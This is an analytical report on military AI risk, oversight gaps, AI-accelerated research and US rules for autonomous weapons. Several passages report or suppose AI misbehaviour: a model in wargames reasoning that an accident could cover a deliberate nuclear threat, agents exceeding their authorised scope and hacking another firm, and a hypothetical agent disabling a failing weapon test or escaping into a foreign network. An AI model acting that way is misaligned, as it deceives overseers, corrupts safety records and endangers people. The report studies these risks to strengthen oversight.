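Short warning times can cause a disaster even if people make every decision. On 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a Soviet early-warning centre near Moscow when a new satellite system reported an American missile launch, and then four more. Relations were already tense because Soviet forces had shot down a South Korean airliner three weeks earlier, killing 269 people. Petrov told his superiors it was a false alarm because he thought nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles, he did not trust the new system, and ground radars showed nothing. The satellites had mistaken sunlight reflected from high clouds for missile launches.

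Petrov could not have launched anything himself, and his superiors might also have judged the alarm false, so we cannot know whether he prevented a war. He later said he had never been certain that the alarm was false.

An invented example shows how much a second source of information can help. Suppose the chance of a real attack on any given day is 1 in 100,000 and the chance of a false alarm is 1 in 1,000. When an alarm sounds, the chance that it is real is only about 1 per cent. Suppose also that an independent radar detects 95 per cent of real attacks and wrongly confirms 1 per cent of false alarms. If the radar shows nothing, the chance of a real attack falls to about 1 in 2,000. If it confirms the alarm, the chance rises to about 49 per cent, so even after two warnings an attack is about as likely to be false as real. An officer who must act before the radar reports has to rely on the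 first alarm alone.

An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to arrive. A missile fired from nearby may take ten minutes, and drones hidden close to their targets may take less. Shorter arrival times give staff less time to check warnings, and automation bias makes them less likely to use the time they have.

Software could have applied Petrov's reasoning if engineers had programmed it to wait for radar and to doubt an attack of only five missiles. But they would have had to think of those rules beforehand, and they had not foreseen the sunlight on the clouds. American warning staff dealt with similar surprises. In November 1979 data from an exercise appeared on their live displays, and in June 1980 a faulty computer chip generated reports of incoming missiles. Both times they checked the sensors and found no attack.

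AI could also make governments nervous long before there is any warning of an attack. Defense One's *Experts Say AI Could Raise the Risks of Nuclear War* (2018) reports on a RAND working group that considered what would happen if AI became much better at analysing intelligence and sensor data. A country might conclude that its rivals could find its nuclear weapons, and take drastic steps to keep up. The experts also worried that commanders might launch a strike on the advice of AI assistants that had received false information. Rendall and colleagues add that fear of losing its weapons in a first strike can make a state quick to use them, even if the fear is unjustified.

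### When a weapon attacks by mistake

After an attack, a government will want to know whether its rival ordered it. If an autonomous weapon attacked because of a software fault, its owner may need days to establish that from the logs. The owner must then convince a rival who knows that a deliberate attacker would also blame a fault. The best proof may be in code that the owner wants to keep secret. If the weapon was updated shortly before the attack, the rival's knowledge of its past behavior will not help.

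Payne's accident rule created this problem in 86 per cent of his games. The models could not tell an opponent's accidents from deliberate escalation, and some tried to exploit the confusion. In several games, Claude reasoned that an accident unknown to its opponent could provide cover for a deliberate nuclear threat.

On 9 March 2022 India accidentally fired an unarmed cruise missile, which flew more than 100 kilometres into Pakistan before crashing. Both countries have nuclear weapons, and India took two days to publicly admit the accident. Pakistan protested but did not fire back. Its officers could see that there was only one missile and wait to learn more. An automated defence programmed to strike the launch site could have retaliated within minutes.

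### Delegating because the other side might

In peacetime, commanders may also give machines authority they would rather keep, because they expect a rival to do the same. The American armed forces follow this reasoning in the targeting guidance they revised in April 2026. In a new chapter on the future, they forecast that the speed of war and adversaries' advances in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems", though they do not order it to do so. The document also warns of "serious moral and legal dilemmas", calls for ethical guidelines without providing them, and holds commanders responsible whatever tools they use.

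Asked about the change, a Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI technologies "do not autonomously select or strike targets" and that commanders remain in charge of every decision. The official was describing the present, so this does not contradict the chapter. The statement is harder to reconcile with Patriot's automatic mode, unless the Pentagon does not count that software as AI.

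Chinese or Russian planners who read about the chapter have a reason to prepare for fully autonomous American forces. American planners could then cite those preparations as proof that the forecast was right. As in the stag hunt, both sides might prefer to keep people in control, but each will give up that control if it doubts the other will keep it.

Governments may delegate decisions to machines to show resolve as well as to act faster. Players in RAND's game used autonomy settings this way. Payne mentions experimental work by Schwartz and Horowitz which suggests that automation may make a nuclear threat more credible because people have less control over carrying it out. A government could therefore hand over control as a bargaining tactic during a crisis, when a mistake would do the most harm.

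The Soviet Union's Perimeter system, often called the "dead hand", partly automated nuclear retaliation in case an attack killed the country's leaders. Accounts differ on how much it left to people. Rendall and colleagues see it as a precedent and think automated launch decisions might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground. But Perimeter may also have made hasty decisions less likely, because leaders who know that retaliation will follow even if they die have less reason to launch on an uncertain warning.

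### Why machines could make a crisis easier to contain

A government can tolerate the loss of a machine more easily than the loss of a crew. On 20 June 2019 Iran shot down an American Global Hawk surveillance drone, worth more than $100 million, near the Strait of Hormuz. The two governments disagreed about whether it had entered Iranian airspace. President Trump prepared to strike Iran, then called off the attack. He said he had learned that about 150 people could die, and that this was out of proportion to shooting down an unmanned drone. An Iranian commander said his forces could have hit an American aircraft with 35 people on board but had chosen not to.

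In December of that year a rocket attack in Iraq killed an American contractor. The United States bombed the militia it blamed, whose supporters then attacked the American embassy in Baghdad. A week after the contractor's death, an American drone strike killed the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani. The two crises differed in many ways, but they fit the idea that deaths make restraint harder.

Uncrewed weapons may also be attacked more often, because attackers expect a milder response. Wong and colleagues concluded that crewed forces may deter better than uncrewed ones. The restraint of 2019 followed the loss of a drone. But if a drone kills people by mistake, the other government has deaths to respond to, just as it would after an attack by a pilot.

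Machines also do not panic. A frightened sentry may shoot first because hesitating could get him killed, while designers can program a drone to hold fire even under attack. Rendall and colleagues accept that AI might be less prone to the emotions and mental limits that lead people to misjudge a rival. But fear can also restrain people. Payne notes that intense fear shaped how Kennedy and Khrushchev handled the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. James Johnson, a specialist in nuclear strategy, argues that AI advice will be fundamentally destabilising if it replaces human empathy and intuition. A drone's lack of fear helps only if its designers program it to wait longer before firing, and an armed force that expects to lose if it fires second will probably program it to fire sooner.

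Leaders still control most of the steps from a clash to a war, and this is the strongest reason to doubt a flash war. Commanders set the time and area in which an autonomous weapon may fight. An invasion needs fuel, troops and orders to thousands of people, and nuclear weapons have separate launch procedures. If the drones on a disputed border destroyed one another in ten minutes, the two governments would still have to decide what to do next.

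Leaders would have to decide how to respond with their border defences gone and perhaps no clear idea of who had started the fighting. They might strike deeper because they feared another attack. Humans would make that decision, but the machines' actions would already have ruled out some of the peaceful options.

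## Would AI that does its own research widen the gap?

AI has so far sped up single steps in weapons development, such as choosing a bearing. It could do far more if it took over AI research itself, because each generation of AI systems would then help build the next one faster, a process called recursive self-improvement (RSI). An organisation could run thousands of artificial researchers day and night, limited mainly by computing power, and assign some of them to guidance software, jammers or new materials. Weapons engineers might then make several years of progress in a few months, while the officials who approve the results would still need days to read a test report.

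Rendall and colleagues quote William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse of Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, who think "a century's worth of technological progress in a decade seems likely" if AI keeps growing and nobody agrees to slow it down. At that rate, five years of progress would take six months. Rendall and colleagues also cite a 2023 survey of AI researchers, in which more than half thought there was at least an even chance that technology would be advancing over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks. These forecasts are about technology in general and don't cover how well anyone would be able to check it.

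### Oversight needed and oversight achieved

Chan and colleagues define oversight as the extent to which people understand AI research and exercise informed control over it, for example by checking AI-written code for errors. The oversight gap is the difference between how much oversight the research needs (oversight demand) and how much it gets (oversight achieved).

Chan and colleagues also define oversight capacity as the oversight people could exercise with their expertise, staff and tools. Suppose a weapons laboratory's work needs 80 hours of checking a week. Its reviewers have 100 hours available, but managers assign them to other work for half of them. Capacity is 100 hours, demand is 80 and oversight achieved is 50, so the gap is 30 hours. Hiring more reviewers would not close the gap unless managers gave them time to review.

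Researchers might use the time that automation saves them to do research faster, which would create more to check. Safety work may also speed up less than capabilities work because its results are harder to measure, especially if AI systems hide their own misbehaviour. Among other measurements, Chan and colleagues propose that companies count the defects in finished AI-produced work and compare the work that people checked closely with the work they barely looked at. This would help show whether the gap is growing, but little such data existed when they wrote in March 2026.

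### How much AI research AI now does

In September 2026, Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, published an index of how much of its research Claude does. The scale runs from 0 (no AI involvement) to 5 (AI works with no human involvement). At level 4, Claude "leads", meaning it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Claude did not reach level 5 in any area that Anthropic measured.

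Anthropic rated its own work, and it has a commercial interest in Claude looking capable. A high score also does not mean that research has sped up. If Claude leads the quick tasks and people still do the slow ones, the company may take about as long as before to finish its next model.

The same announcement describes oversight in unusual detail. About 30,000 AI agents were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at a time in August. An automated monitor checked every action before an agent carried it out and blocked about one in 47,000, which works out to roughly 21,000 of the billion or so decisions the company analysed. Anthropic's monitoring also flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week for further review, and about 50 of those reached a person. If people spent half an hour on each flagged transcript, Anthropic would need 1,250 full-time reviewers. The 50 may well be the ones that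 matter, but that depends on how well the software chooses them.

Independent tests of whether AI speeds up technical work have given mixed results. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found in early 2025 that experienced programmers took 19 per cent longer to finish tasks when they used AI. In a follow-up, METR (2026) estimated that some of the same programmers now took 18 per cent less time with AI and that newly recruited ones took 4 per cent less. Both estimates were compatible with no effect. METR thought the true gain could be much larger, because the experiment had missed some of the programmers and tasks that benefit most.

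AI systems have made clearer progress at repeating other people's research. In the CORE-Bench test, a model must use a published paper's code and data to reproduce its results. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that AI systems succeeded about 20 per cent of the time in 2024 and had nearly solved the test 15 months later. But the model does not have to choose a question worth asking, which is a large part of original research.

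### Has AI doubled the pace?

In its public risk report in August 2026, Anthropic said AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in a private version, where its central estimate was just below two and it considered a higher figure plausible. In September, Anthropic estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times in the technical report on its Opus 5.5 model, according to the blogger thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

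The most thorough outside assessment appeared on 5 November, after METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing staff. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before on an index of benchmarks (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Overall, METR judged that progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled, though it would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3.

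METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training had not caused the change. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the change, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). On the simplest reading, AI alone would then have raised the pace by about 80 per cent, which is close to the August estimate but short of a doubling. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR nevertheless concluded that the public August report had understated the acceleration.

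Anthropic employees reported far higher gains. In informal polls, those who used the company's best unreleased model thought it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, because people had given them little thought and because a programmer who works faster may just spend more time waiting for experiments to finish.

Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied that publishing the causes of the speed-up could give other developers a road map, and he promised a report with the company's own analysis, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). METR warned that its index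 covers tasks with easily checked answers and may exaggerate the improvement. Progress before October 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look fast.

AI can widen the gap without replacing researchers. In a review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) criticised the company for overlooking the possibility that research would speed up substantially before AI fully automated it. By autumn, staff were telling METR that AI helped mainly as an assistant. A government that waits for fully automated research before strengthening review could therefore act too late.

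### From AI research to weapons

None of these measurements covers work on weapons. They apply to a weapons programme only if much of its research consists of well-specified tasks with results a computer can check. Improving a program that recognises tanks in photographs is such a task, but finding out whether a new fuse still works after a month in the mud is not.

Research must also take up most of the development cycle. Even if research became instant, a four-year programme would shrink to four months only if research had taken up 92 per cent of the time. Manufacturing and testing normally take more than the remaining 8 per cent. The laboratory would also need models about as good as Anthropic's unreleased ones, and enough computing power to run them on networks cleared for secret work.

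Finally, the gap widens only if review speeds up less than research. There is some evidence that this happens. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review became the bottleneck at Anthropic as Claude wrote more of the code. Those reviewers were checking ordinary software and had some of the best AI tools. Military lawyers and test officers with older tools could fall further behind, although they will have less to review if factories and test ranges slow the programme.

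The assumptions fit best where the weapon is mostly software, such as targeting programs, a jammer's signal processing, or cyberattack tools. Even a twofold speed-up there could halve the time reviewers have for each change.

### Research agents in a secret laboratory

A weapons laboratory that relied on AI agents would also have to supervise them. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that in 2026 agents at leading AI companies acted outside their authorised scope several times, and OpenAI paused some training after its models hacked another company.

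In a classified programme, an agent that exceeded its instructions might have access to weapon designs and the code that tests them. It could disable a failing test to finish its task, and the reviewers would then receive a weapon whose test record showed no failures. They could catch the change if they kept a separate copy of the tests, but they would need to suspect the agent as well as the weapon.

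Secrecy would make such behaviour harder to discover. When a company's agent breaks into another firm's systems, the victim can complain publicly and outside researchers can investigate. But few people have clearance for a secret programme, and those who do may not be allowed to exchange findings with other laboratories. If an agent escaped into a foreign network, the government there might mistake the intrusion for a deliberate attack, and the laboratory would struggle to prove otherwise without revealing what the agent had been working on.

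### A sudden decisive weapon

In 2025, Jim Mitre and Joel Predd of RAND identified five security problems posed by artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. The first is the sudden appearance of a "wonder weapon". Their example is a tool so good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in an enemy's networks that one cyberattack would leave the enemy unable to respond with its own. The first state to have such a weapon could upset the military balance before others found a way to counter it. Mitre and Predd do not predict that this will happen, but they want governments to prepare for several possibilities because nobody knows which will come about.

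Such a weapon would be especially hard for humans to review. Its makers could not rehearse the attack on the enemy's real network without giving it away, so reviewers would have to rely on a simulation. The government would also believe that its advantage might vanish within weeks, so another month of tests would mean risking the whole advantage.

James Fearon, a political scientist whom Rendall and colleagues cite, doubts that AI could give one side this kind of dominance over a nuclear power. Others fear that AI might find a rival's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or enable missile defences to stop every incoming missile. Fearon thinks countermeasures could defeat such efforts, even against superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Other sceptics expect spies to steal any breakthrough before its owner gains much from it.

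Fearon's argument is strong where a state needs only a few surviving weapons to deter an attack. If one submarine can destroy several cities, an attacker has to find every submarine, and even a long lead in research may not make that possible. Countries without nuclear weapons have no such protection, and a new cyber weapon or drone could decide a war against them.

### Factories that build factories

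A state may also gain a decisive advantage by producing far more weapons of ordinary kinds. In *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of Forethought argue that AI could transform industry in three stages. AI would first direct human workers, which Davidson and Hadshar think could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. Robots would then replace the workers, and robot factories could build copies of themselves about once a year. Much later, microscopic machines might copy themselves in days or weeks.

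If output doubled every year, the ten million drones a year that Zelensky claims for Ukraine would become 80 million in three years. Extra copies of an approved drone would not add designs for reviewers to examine, but a flaw they missed would be in eight times as many drones. In Chan and colleagues' terms, oversight demand rises because each decision carries higher stakes.

The main reply, from Fearon and Paul Scharre, is that even brilliant ideas must go through procurement and production before anyone can use them. A robot factory also needs ore, electricity, land and explosives, and the firms that supply them would have to grow at the same speed. Davidson and Hadshar answer that robots could do the mining and building too. But robots would need years to build the first mines and power stations, so weapons output would probably rise well after research had sped up.

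Rivals could photograph this growth from space, as American satellites photographed Soviet missile sites. They would know where the factories were and roughly how long they had before the balance turned against them.

### Sabotage and striking first

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology executive Alexandr Wang, proposes a way to deter states from seeking dominance through AI. If one state tried, rivals who feared its breakthrough would sabotage its project. They might begin with covert cyberattacks on the training of its models and go as far as bombing its data centres. Because each great power could do this to the others, none should expect to succeed. Hendrycks and his co-authors call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and think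 it already roughly describes the great powers' position. They suggest that states announce in advance how they would escalate, and keep data centres away from cities.

Deterrence of this kind depends on whether rivals can recognise a bid for dominance. METR had 11 weeks of access to Anthropic's unpublished results and still could not rule out a speed-up as small as 1.3 times or as large as three. A foreign intelligence service would normally know less, so it might miss a real bid or mistake ordinary research for one. A state that expected sabotage would also have reason to hide its laboratories, which would make both mistakes more likely.

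The threat also seems unlikely to work. Rendall and colleagues are unsure whether cyberattacks could stop a determined programme. The two leading countries in AI, the United States and China, both have nuclear weapons, and it is hard to imagine either going to war over research that looks harmless. But Rendall and colleagues do not rule out war. The United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and a government might do so again if it could see a rival's AI rapidly improving itself.

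Speed makes a first strike more tempting, as an invented example shows. A state has a 50 per cent chance of winning a war today, which will fall to 10 per cent if its rival's research succeeds. Everything at stake is worth 100 points. The state would lose 30 points by fighting, whatever the outcome, and in peacetime it can keep a share equal to its chance of winning. Attacking now is worth 50 − 30 = 20 points. If the research succeeds with probability *q*, waiting is worth 10*q* + 50(1 − *q*) = 50 − 40*q* points. Attacking is therefore better only when *q* is above 75 per cent.

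If success would reduce the state's chances only to 40 per cent, waiting would be worth at least 40 points and the state should never attack. It could reconsider the following year, but not if research packed several years of change into a few months. Nuclear retaliation, by contrast, favours waiting. If it raised the losses from war to 90 points, attacking would be worth −40, and the state should wait even if the research were certain to succeed. Sabotage is harder to judge because the state would lose little if it stayed secret, but it could start the war that both sides want to avoid.

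The fear of falling behind could also make existing disputes more dangerous. Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, and Rendall and colleagues think an AI race would raise the chance of a crisis there turning into war.

They see some protection in the fact that many policymakers still dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, since few governments would start a war over something they don't believe in. But the same disbelief leads governments to neglect the risk of losing control of AI, and it may fade if measurements like METR's keep rising. A government can use such figures to decide how much oversight its own laboratories need, but a rival can read them as a warning that it has little time to act.

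## What can a government change in its own weapons programmes?

A government can strengthen the review of its own weapons without a rival's agreement. It can give reviewers more people, time and tools, or more authority to delay or stop a weapon. Some proposals do neither and only ensure that there is a record when a weapon skips its review. That record may help an investigator later, but troops will already have the weapon by then.

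### Telling Congress about waivers

Since December 2025, American law has required the defence secretary to tell Congress's defence committees about any waiver under Directive 3000.09 within 30 days of issuing it. The notice must explain the waiver, describe the weapon and state how long the waiver should last, according to the text reproduced in *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, an entry in the AI policy database AGORA. The same section adds legal reviews to the reports Congress receives on the approval of lethal autonomous weapons.

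The notice of a waiver is mostly a record. A committee may read it after a unit has used the weapon, or even after the weapon has become obsolete, if technology changes as fast as it did in Ukraine in early 2025. Congress could then hold a hearing or refuse to fund more of the weapons, but the section gives it no power to block the waiver.

The duty to notify Congress is also limited to waivers under the directive or its successor. Weapons in the four exempt groups need no waiver, and no weapon would need one if a rewritten directive dropped the senior review. If the Barrier Removal Board used its own powers to set aside the review, the Pentagon might argue that it did not have to notify Congress.

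In June 2026, Senator Gallego wrote to Hegseth to ask for information about rewriting the directive before the decision was made. Gallego (2026) asked six questions, including how the new version would prevent friendly fire, whether the Pentagon had briefed allies on autonomous weapons in their territory, and whether the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group had any staff dedicated to civilian harm. The last question is about capacity, since Central Command's civilian harm team had shrunk to one person before the Minab strike. Gallego asked for answers by 26 June, but a single senator cannot compel a defense secretary to reply.

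Congressional committees can issue subpoenas, and Democrats will chair them from 3 January 2027, having won both houses in November. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026), Adam Smith, who is in line to chair the House Armed Services Committee, says its Democrats' top priority will be overseeing the Pentagon and the administration.

### The Senate's rules for autonomous weapons

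On 10 June 2026 the US Senate Armed Services Committee approved rules for autonomous weapons as part of the annual defence policy bill. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) lists the main ones. Operators must be able to supervise a weapon, intervene and take manual control, and the weapon must record the data and logic behind its choice of targets. The bill would also forbid AI from deciding to launch a nuclear weapon. However, the committee's text urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomy.

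The bill would also write the directive's senior review into law, so neither the Barrier Removal Board nor a rewritten directive could remove the review.

The bill does less to increase capacity. It makes the operational test office responsible for ensuring that these weapons work against an enemy who adapts, but the Pentagon's budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds. If Congress approved both that cut and the 42 per cent increase Trump wants for the Pentagon as a whole, the office's share of the defence budget would fall by about three-quarters.

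Tsotniashvili, a specialist quoted by Small Wars Journal (2026), called codifying the directive necessary but insufficient, because it needs more detail to make oversight "meaningful rather than ceremonial". One detail that matters is how long the human override would last. The committee based its text on a bill by Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed. According to a memo quoted in Axios' *Dems introduce bill for "responsible" defense AI* (2026), that bill was to require an override "until AI systems achieve a reliability threshold", so whoever set the threshold would decide when people could no longer intervene.

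U.S. Senator Adam Schiff's competing bill, the *HALO Act* (2026), would require each system to have individuals who are accountable for it. A named official has a personal reason to insist on proper tests, but without the power to refuse a weapon, that official would only be someone to blame.

The committee's rules are not yet law. The House passed a version in July that leaves more to the Pentagon, and a Senate vote to begin debate failed on 14 July. Staff from the two armed services committees have been negotiating a compromise since then. At the start of December, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) described lawmakers still trying to add chip export limits to the compromise. If Congress does not finish by 3 January, both bills lapse. Reed is in line to chair the Senate committee after that, so his rules would probably come back.

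### Rules for AI-written code

The Pentagon's September 2026 software instruction gives a person the authority to refuse an AI-generated change to a function that affects safety or security. It also slightly increases developers' capacity to review AI-generated code, by requiring them to be trained in the vulnerabilities that AI commonly introduces and to check the code for subtle bugs and logical errors (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*).

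But the instruction also encourages the armed services to use AI to write software faster. If a team produces three times as much code and has to check it all as carefully as before, it needs about three times as many hours of review. The published accounts mention neither extra reviewers nor a requirement that the person who approves a change come from outside the team that wrote it. Without one, a developer could be approving a teammate's work the night before a deadline.

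The required list of the AI models used is only a record, but it could help engineers trace faults. If they discover that a model tends to write code that mishandles lost radio links, they can search the lists for every weapon whose software it helped to write. Without the lists, they would have to inspect each weapon's code or wait for another failure.

### Which updates need a new review?

Reviewers could set measurable limits when they first approve a weapon, so that officials don't have to judge whether a later change is "material" or "substantial". Suppose they approve a strike drone on three conditions: it mistakes at most 0.5 per cent of civilian vehicles for targets, it attacks only tanks and artillery, and an operator confirms every match. Each later update would take one of three routes.

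| What the update does | What happens |
|---|---|
| Stays within every limit and adds no function | Automated tests and a signature from an independent engineer, within a day |
| Exceeds an error limit, or is for terrain that nobody has tested | Testers and a lawyer examine the change, within a week |
| Adds a kind of target or a new way to start an attack, or removes a condition of the approval | Full review |

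In tests, the update that teaches the drone to recognise tanks covered with tyres helps it find more of them, but the drone also mistakes 0.9 per cent of civilian vehicles for targets, mostly heavily loaded farm trailers. The update therefore needs the one-week review. If the developers can reduce the rate to 0.3 per cent, the update can go to the troops the next day.

Showing that the error rate is low enough takes a lot of data. If the true rate were 0.5 per cent, the drone would have about a 5 per cent chance of getting through 600 images of civilian vehicles without a mistake (0.995^600 ≈ 0.05), so testers could treat such a result as good evidence that the rate is lower. But an update with a true rate of 0.3 per cent would pass this test only about one time in six. To approve most updates that good, testers would need several thousand images and would have to allow some mistakes.

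The limits must stay fixed between full reviews. If the rule let each update raise the error rate by 0.1 percentage points over the previous version, 12 monthly updates could take the rate from 0.3 to 1.5 per cent without requiring a full review.

The third route would also catch the dangerous pair of updates described earlier. The update that lets the drone attack after losing its link removes the operator's confirmation, so it would trigger a full review. The reviewers would then know to reopen any approval that relied on that confirmation.

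A rule like this gives reviewers more authority because a programme manager can't simply declare a change minor. Reviewers also don't have to examine harmless updates. The main weakness is that developers may learn to pass the tests without improving the weapon, so testers have to keep some of their images secret and replace them regularly. Courtney (2026), a US Navy engineering officer, points out in *The AI Acquisition Nexus* that a Pentagon manual already requires the government's test data to be independent of the contractor's training data. Courtney also recommends tiered certification for military AI.

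### More testing, with less repetition

Congress could reserve a fixed share of each programme's software budget for independent testers, so that funding for testing grows with funding for development. A share of spending is harder to manipulate than a payment per version, because developers can raise the number of versions by splitting one update into five. Under proportional funding, missed flaws still rise with the number of versions, but far less than they would with a fixed number of reviewers.

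The armed services waste some of their testing capacity by repeating each other's work. According to Courtney, if the Air Force certifies an AI model that predicts when aircraft engines need maintenance, and the Navy wants to adapt it for ships' turbines, the Navy's testers do not have to read the Air Force's evidence. They may also have to reformat their own test data first, because the services label data differently. A common labelling standard would leave testers more time for testing.

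Courtney also writes that all three services routinely take three to six months or longer to grant an authority to operate, although the Pentagon's target for deploying new AI models is 30 days. The Barrier Removal Board can deal with such delays case by case, but it does not give the services a permanent way to accept models that another service has approved. Without one, officials will still have to either miss the deadline or ask for a waiver.

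The House Armed Services Committee has proposed creating a central repository of test facilities across the country, including university and commercial ones, and allowing regional test hubs. This would help programmes that are waiting for a test range, but those waiting for a test engineer would benefit only if the hubs came with staff.

Testing can also continue after troops receive a weapon. The September instruction requires the armed services to keep monitoring the performance of AI systems in operation. After each flight of a reusable surveillance drone, engineers can compare the software's output with the recorded video. A strike drone destroys itself, and if it has lost its radio link, people may never learn what its camera showed in the last seconds. Monitoring is therefore least effective for strike drones, which need it most. An army could get around this by first running new targeting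 software on surveillance drones, without letting the software control anything.

Both versions of the defence bill would have the Pentagon collect reports of AI failures. Before the 2003 shootdowns, training exercises had already shown that Patriot's equipment for telling friend from foe performed badly, and nobody with authority acted on it. A database of failures would be more useful if a set number of similar reports automatically suspended an update until someone had investigated them.

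### AI that reviews AI

AI can check far more code than people can, but it may miss the same flaws as the AI that wrote the code. Suppose an AI model makes 100 mistakes while writing a weapon's software, then checks its work and corrects 90. A second model normally finds 90 per cent of mistakes. If its blind spots differ from the first model's, it finds nine of the remaining ten and leaves one. But if neither model can detect five of the ten, the second finds 90 per cent of the other five and leaves 5.5 on average. A weaker model that found only 60 per cent of mistakes, but shared none of the first model's blind spots, would be a better reviewer because it would leave four.

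People also share blind spots. In an experiment published in 1986, the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson had students at two American universities, working separately, write 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. When Knight and Leveson ran the programs on a million test cases, different versions failed on the same cases far more often than they would have by chance, presumably because parts of the problem were hard for everybody. AI models that learned from much of the same code could well show the same pattern.

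Using models from two companies should reduce the overlap in the faults they miss, but may not remove it. Engineers can estimate how much remains by collecting real faults that the first model missed and counting how many the second one finds. Invented faults are a poorer test, because both models may recognise them easily. People would also have to check a random sample of the updates that both models passed, since only those could reveal a shared blind spot before troops find it.

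### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

A company that supplies AI can also limit how the military uses it. Anthropic had a $200 million contract with the Pentagon, which insisted in September 2025 that Claude be available for "all lawful uses". Anthropic then agreed to drop all its restrictions except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, according to The Vanguard USA's summary of its court petition in *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered the department to require all AI suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic refused to give up the last two limits, and in March Hegseth designated it a supply-chain risk, which stops contractors from using Claude in their Pentagon work.

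The Pentagon wants to decide which lawful uses it needs, and does not want software that could fail during an operation because of built-in refusals. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has argued that today's most advanced AI is not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting*, he accepts that the military makes operational decisions and says Anthropic's two limits concern broad areas of use. The company claims that the government was punishing it for its public stance on AI safety.

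Two courts have reached different results because Hegseth used two laws to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. On 27 August a federal court in California set aside the first designation. It held that the law, which concerns sabotage or subversion by "an adversary", did not cover a supplier enforcing the terms of its contract in good faith. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the second designation by two votes to one. The second law covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product, and the majority decided that training Claude to refuse certain tasks fitted this, as National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026) explains. The judges had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's good intentions but considered them irrelevant, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

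The second designation stands for now, but Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November. Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably rehear the case, because it had reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018.

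A supplier's refusal is a weak substitute for human review. It adds a check by people who know the model's faults well, but it rules out a whole category of use without examining any particular weapon. The Pentagon can also turn to a competitor that accepts its terms, and voters cannot remove a company's managers for setting the wrong limits. But a contract that permits "any lawful use" has a weakness too, because a use can be lawful even though the model is bad at it. With no limits in the contract, only the government's own testers can find that out and stop the weapon. A contract could help them by requiring the supplier to hand over its records of the model's failures, while leaving the decision to officials.

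### Would a careful country lose?

All these measures restrain only the government that adopts them. Even Coons and Reed (2026), the sponsors of the Senate's rules, warn in *Responsible Artificial Intelligence in Defense Act of 2026* that the United States risks giving up a decisive advantage if it fails to match Chinese and Russian investment in military AI, although they add that "speed must be matched with care". The usual reply is that a country can also lose a war because its weapons are unreliable.

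Which side is right depends on how long review takes compared with the useful life of an update. Suppose an update stays useful for 42 days after the developers finish it, and one in ten has a flaw that makes it worthless. As in the earlier example, reviewers find about 39 per cent of the remaining flaws each day, and developers fix them at once. Without review, an update gives the troops 37.8 useful days on average (42 × 0.9). Two days of review raise the average to 38.5, because removing flaws adds more useful time than the delay takes away. A week of review lowers it to 34.9. In this example, a careful army beats a careless one only if its reviewers are fast. Extra testers and automated checks are therefore easier to defend on military grounds than rules that only add days.

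The calculation leaves out updates that work well against tanks but sometimes hit tractors. Gallego's letter gives a military reason to care about those mistakes too. American forces depend on bases in other countries, and a host government might restrict or withdraw access if an accident killed its citizens. He also warned that an enemy could trick a hastily fielded weapon into causing such an accident. Ukraine is fighting mostly on its own territory and has fewer foreign bases to lose, but it relies on foreign governments for weapons and money, and they could be just as angry about civilian deaths.

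## What limits could rival states agree on?

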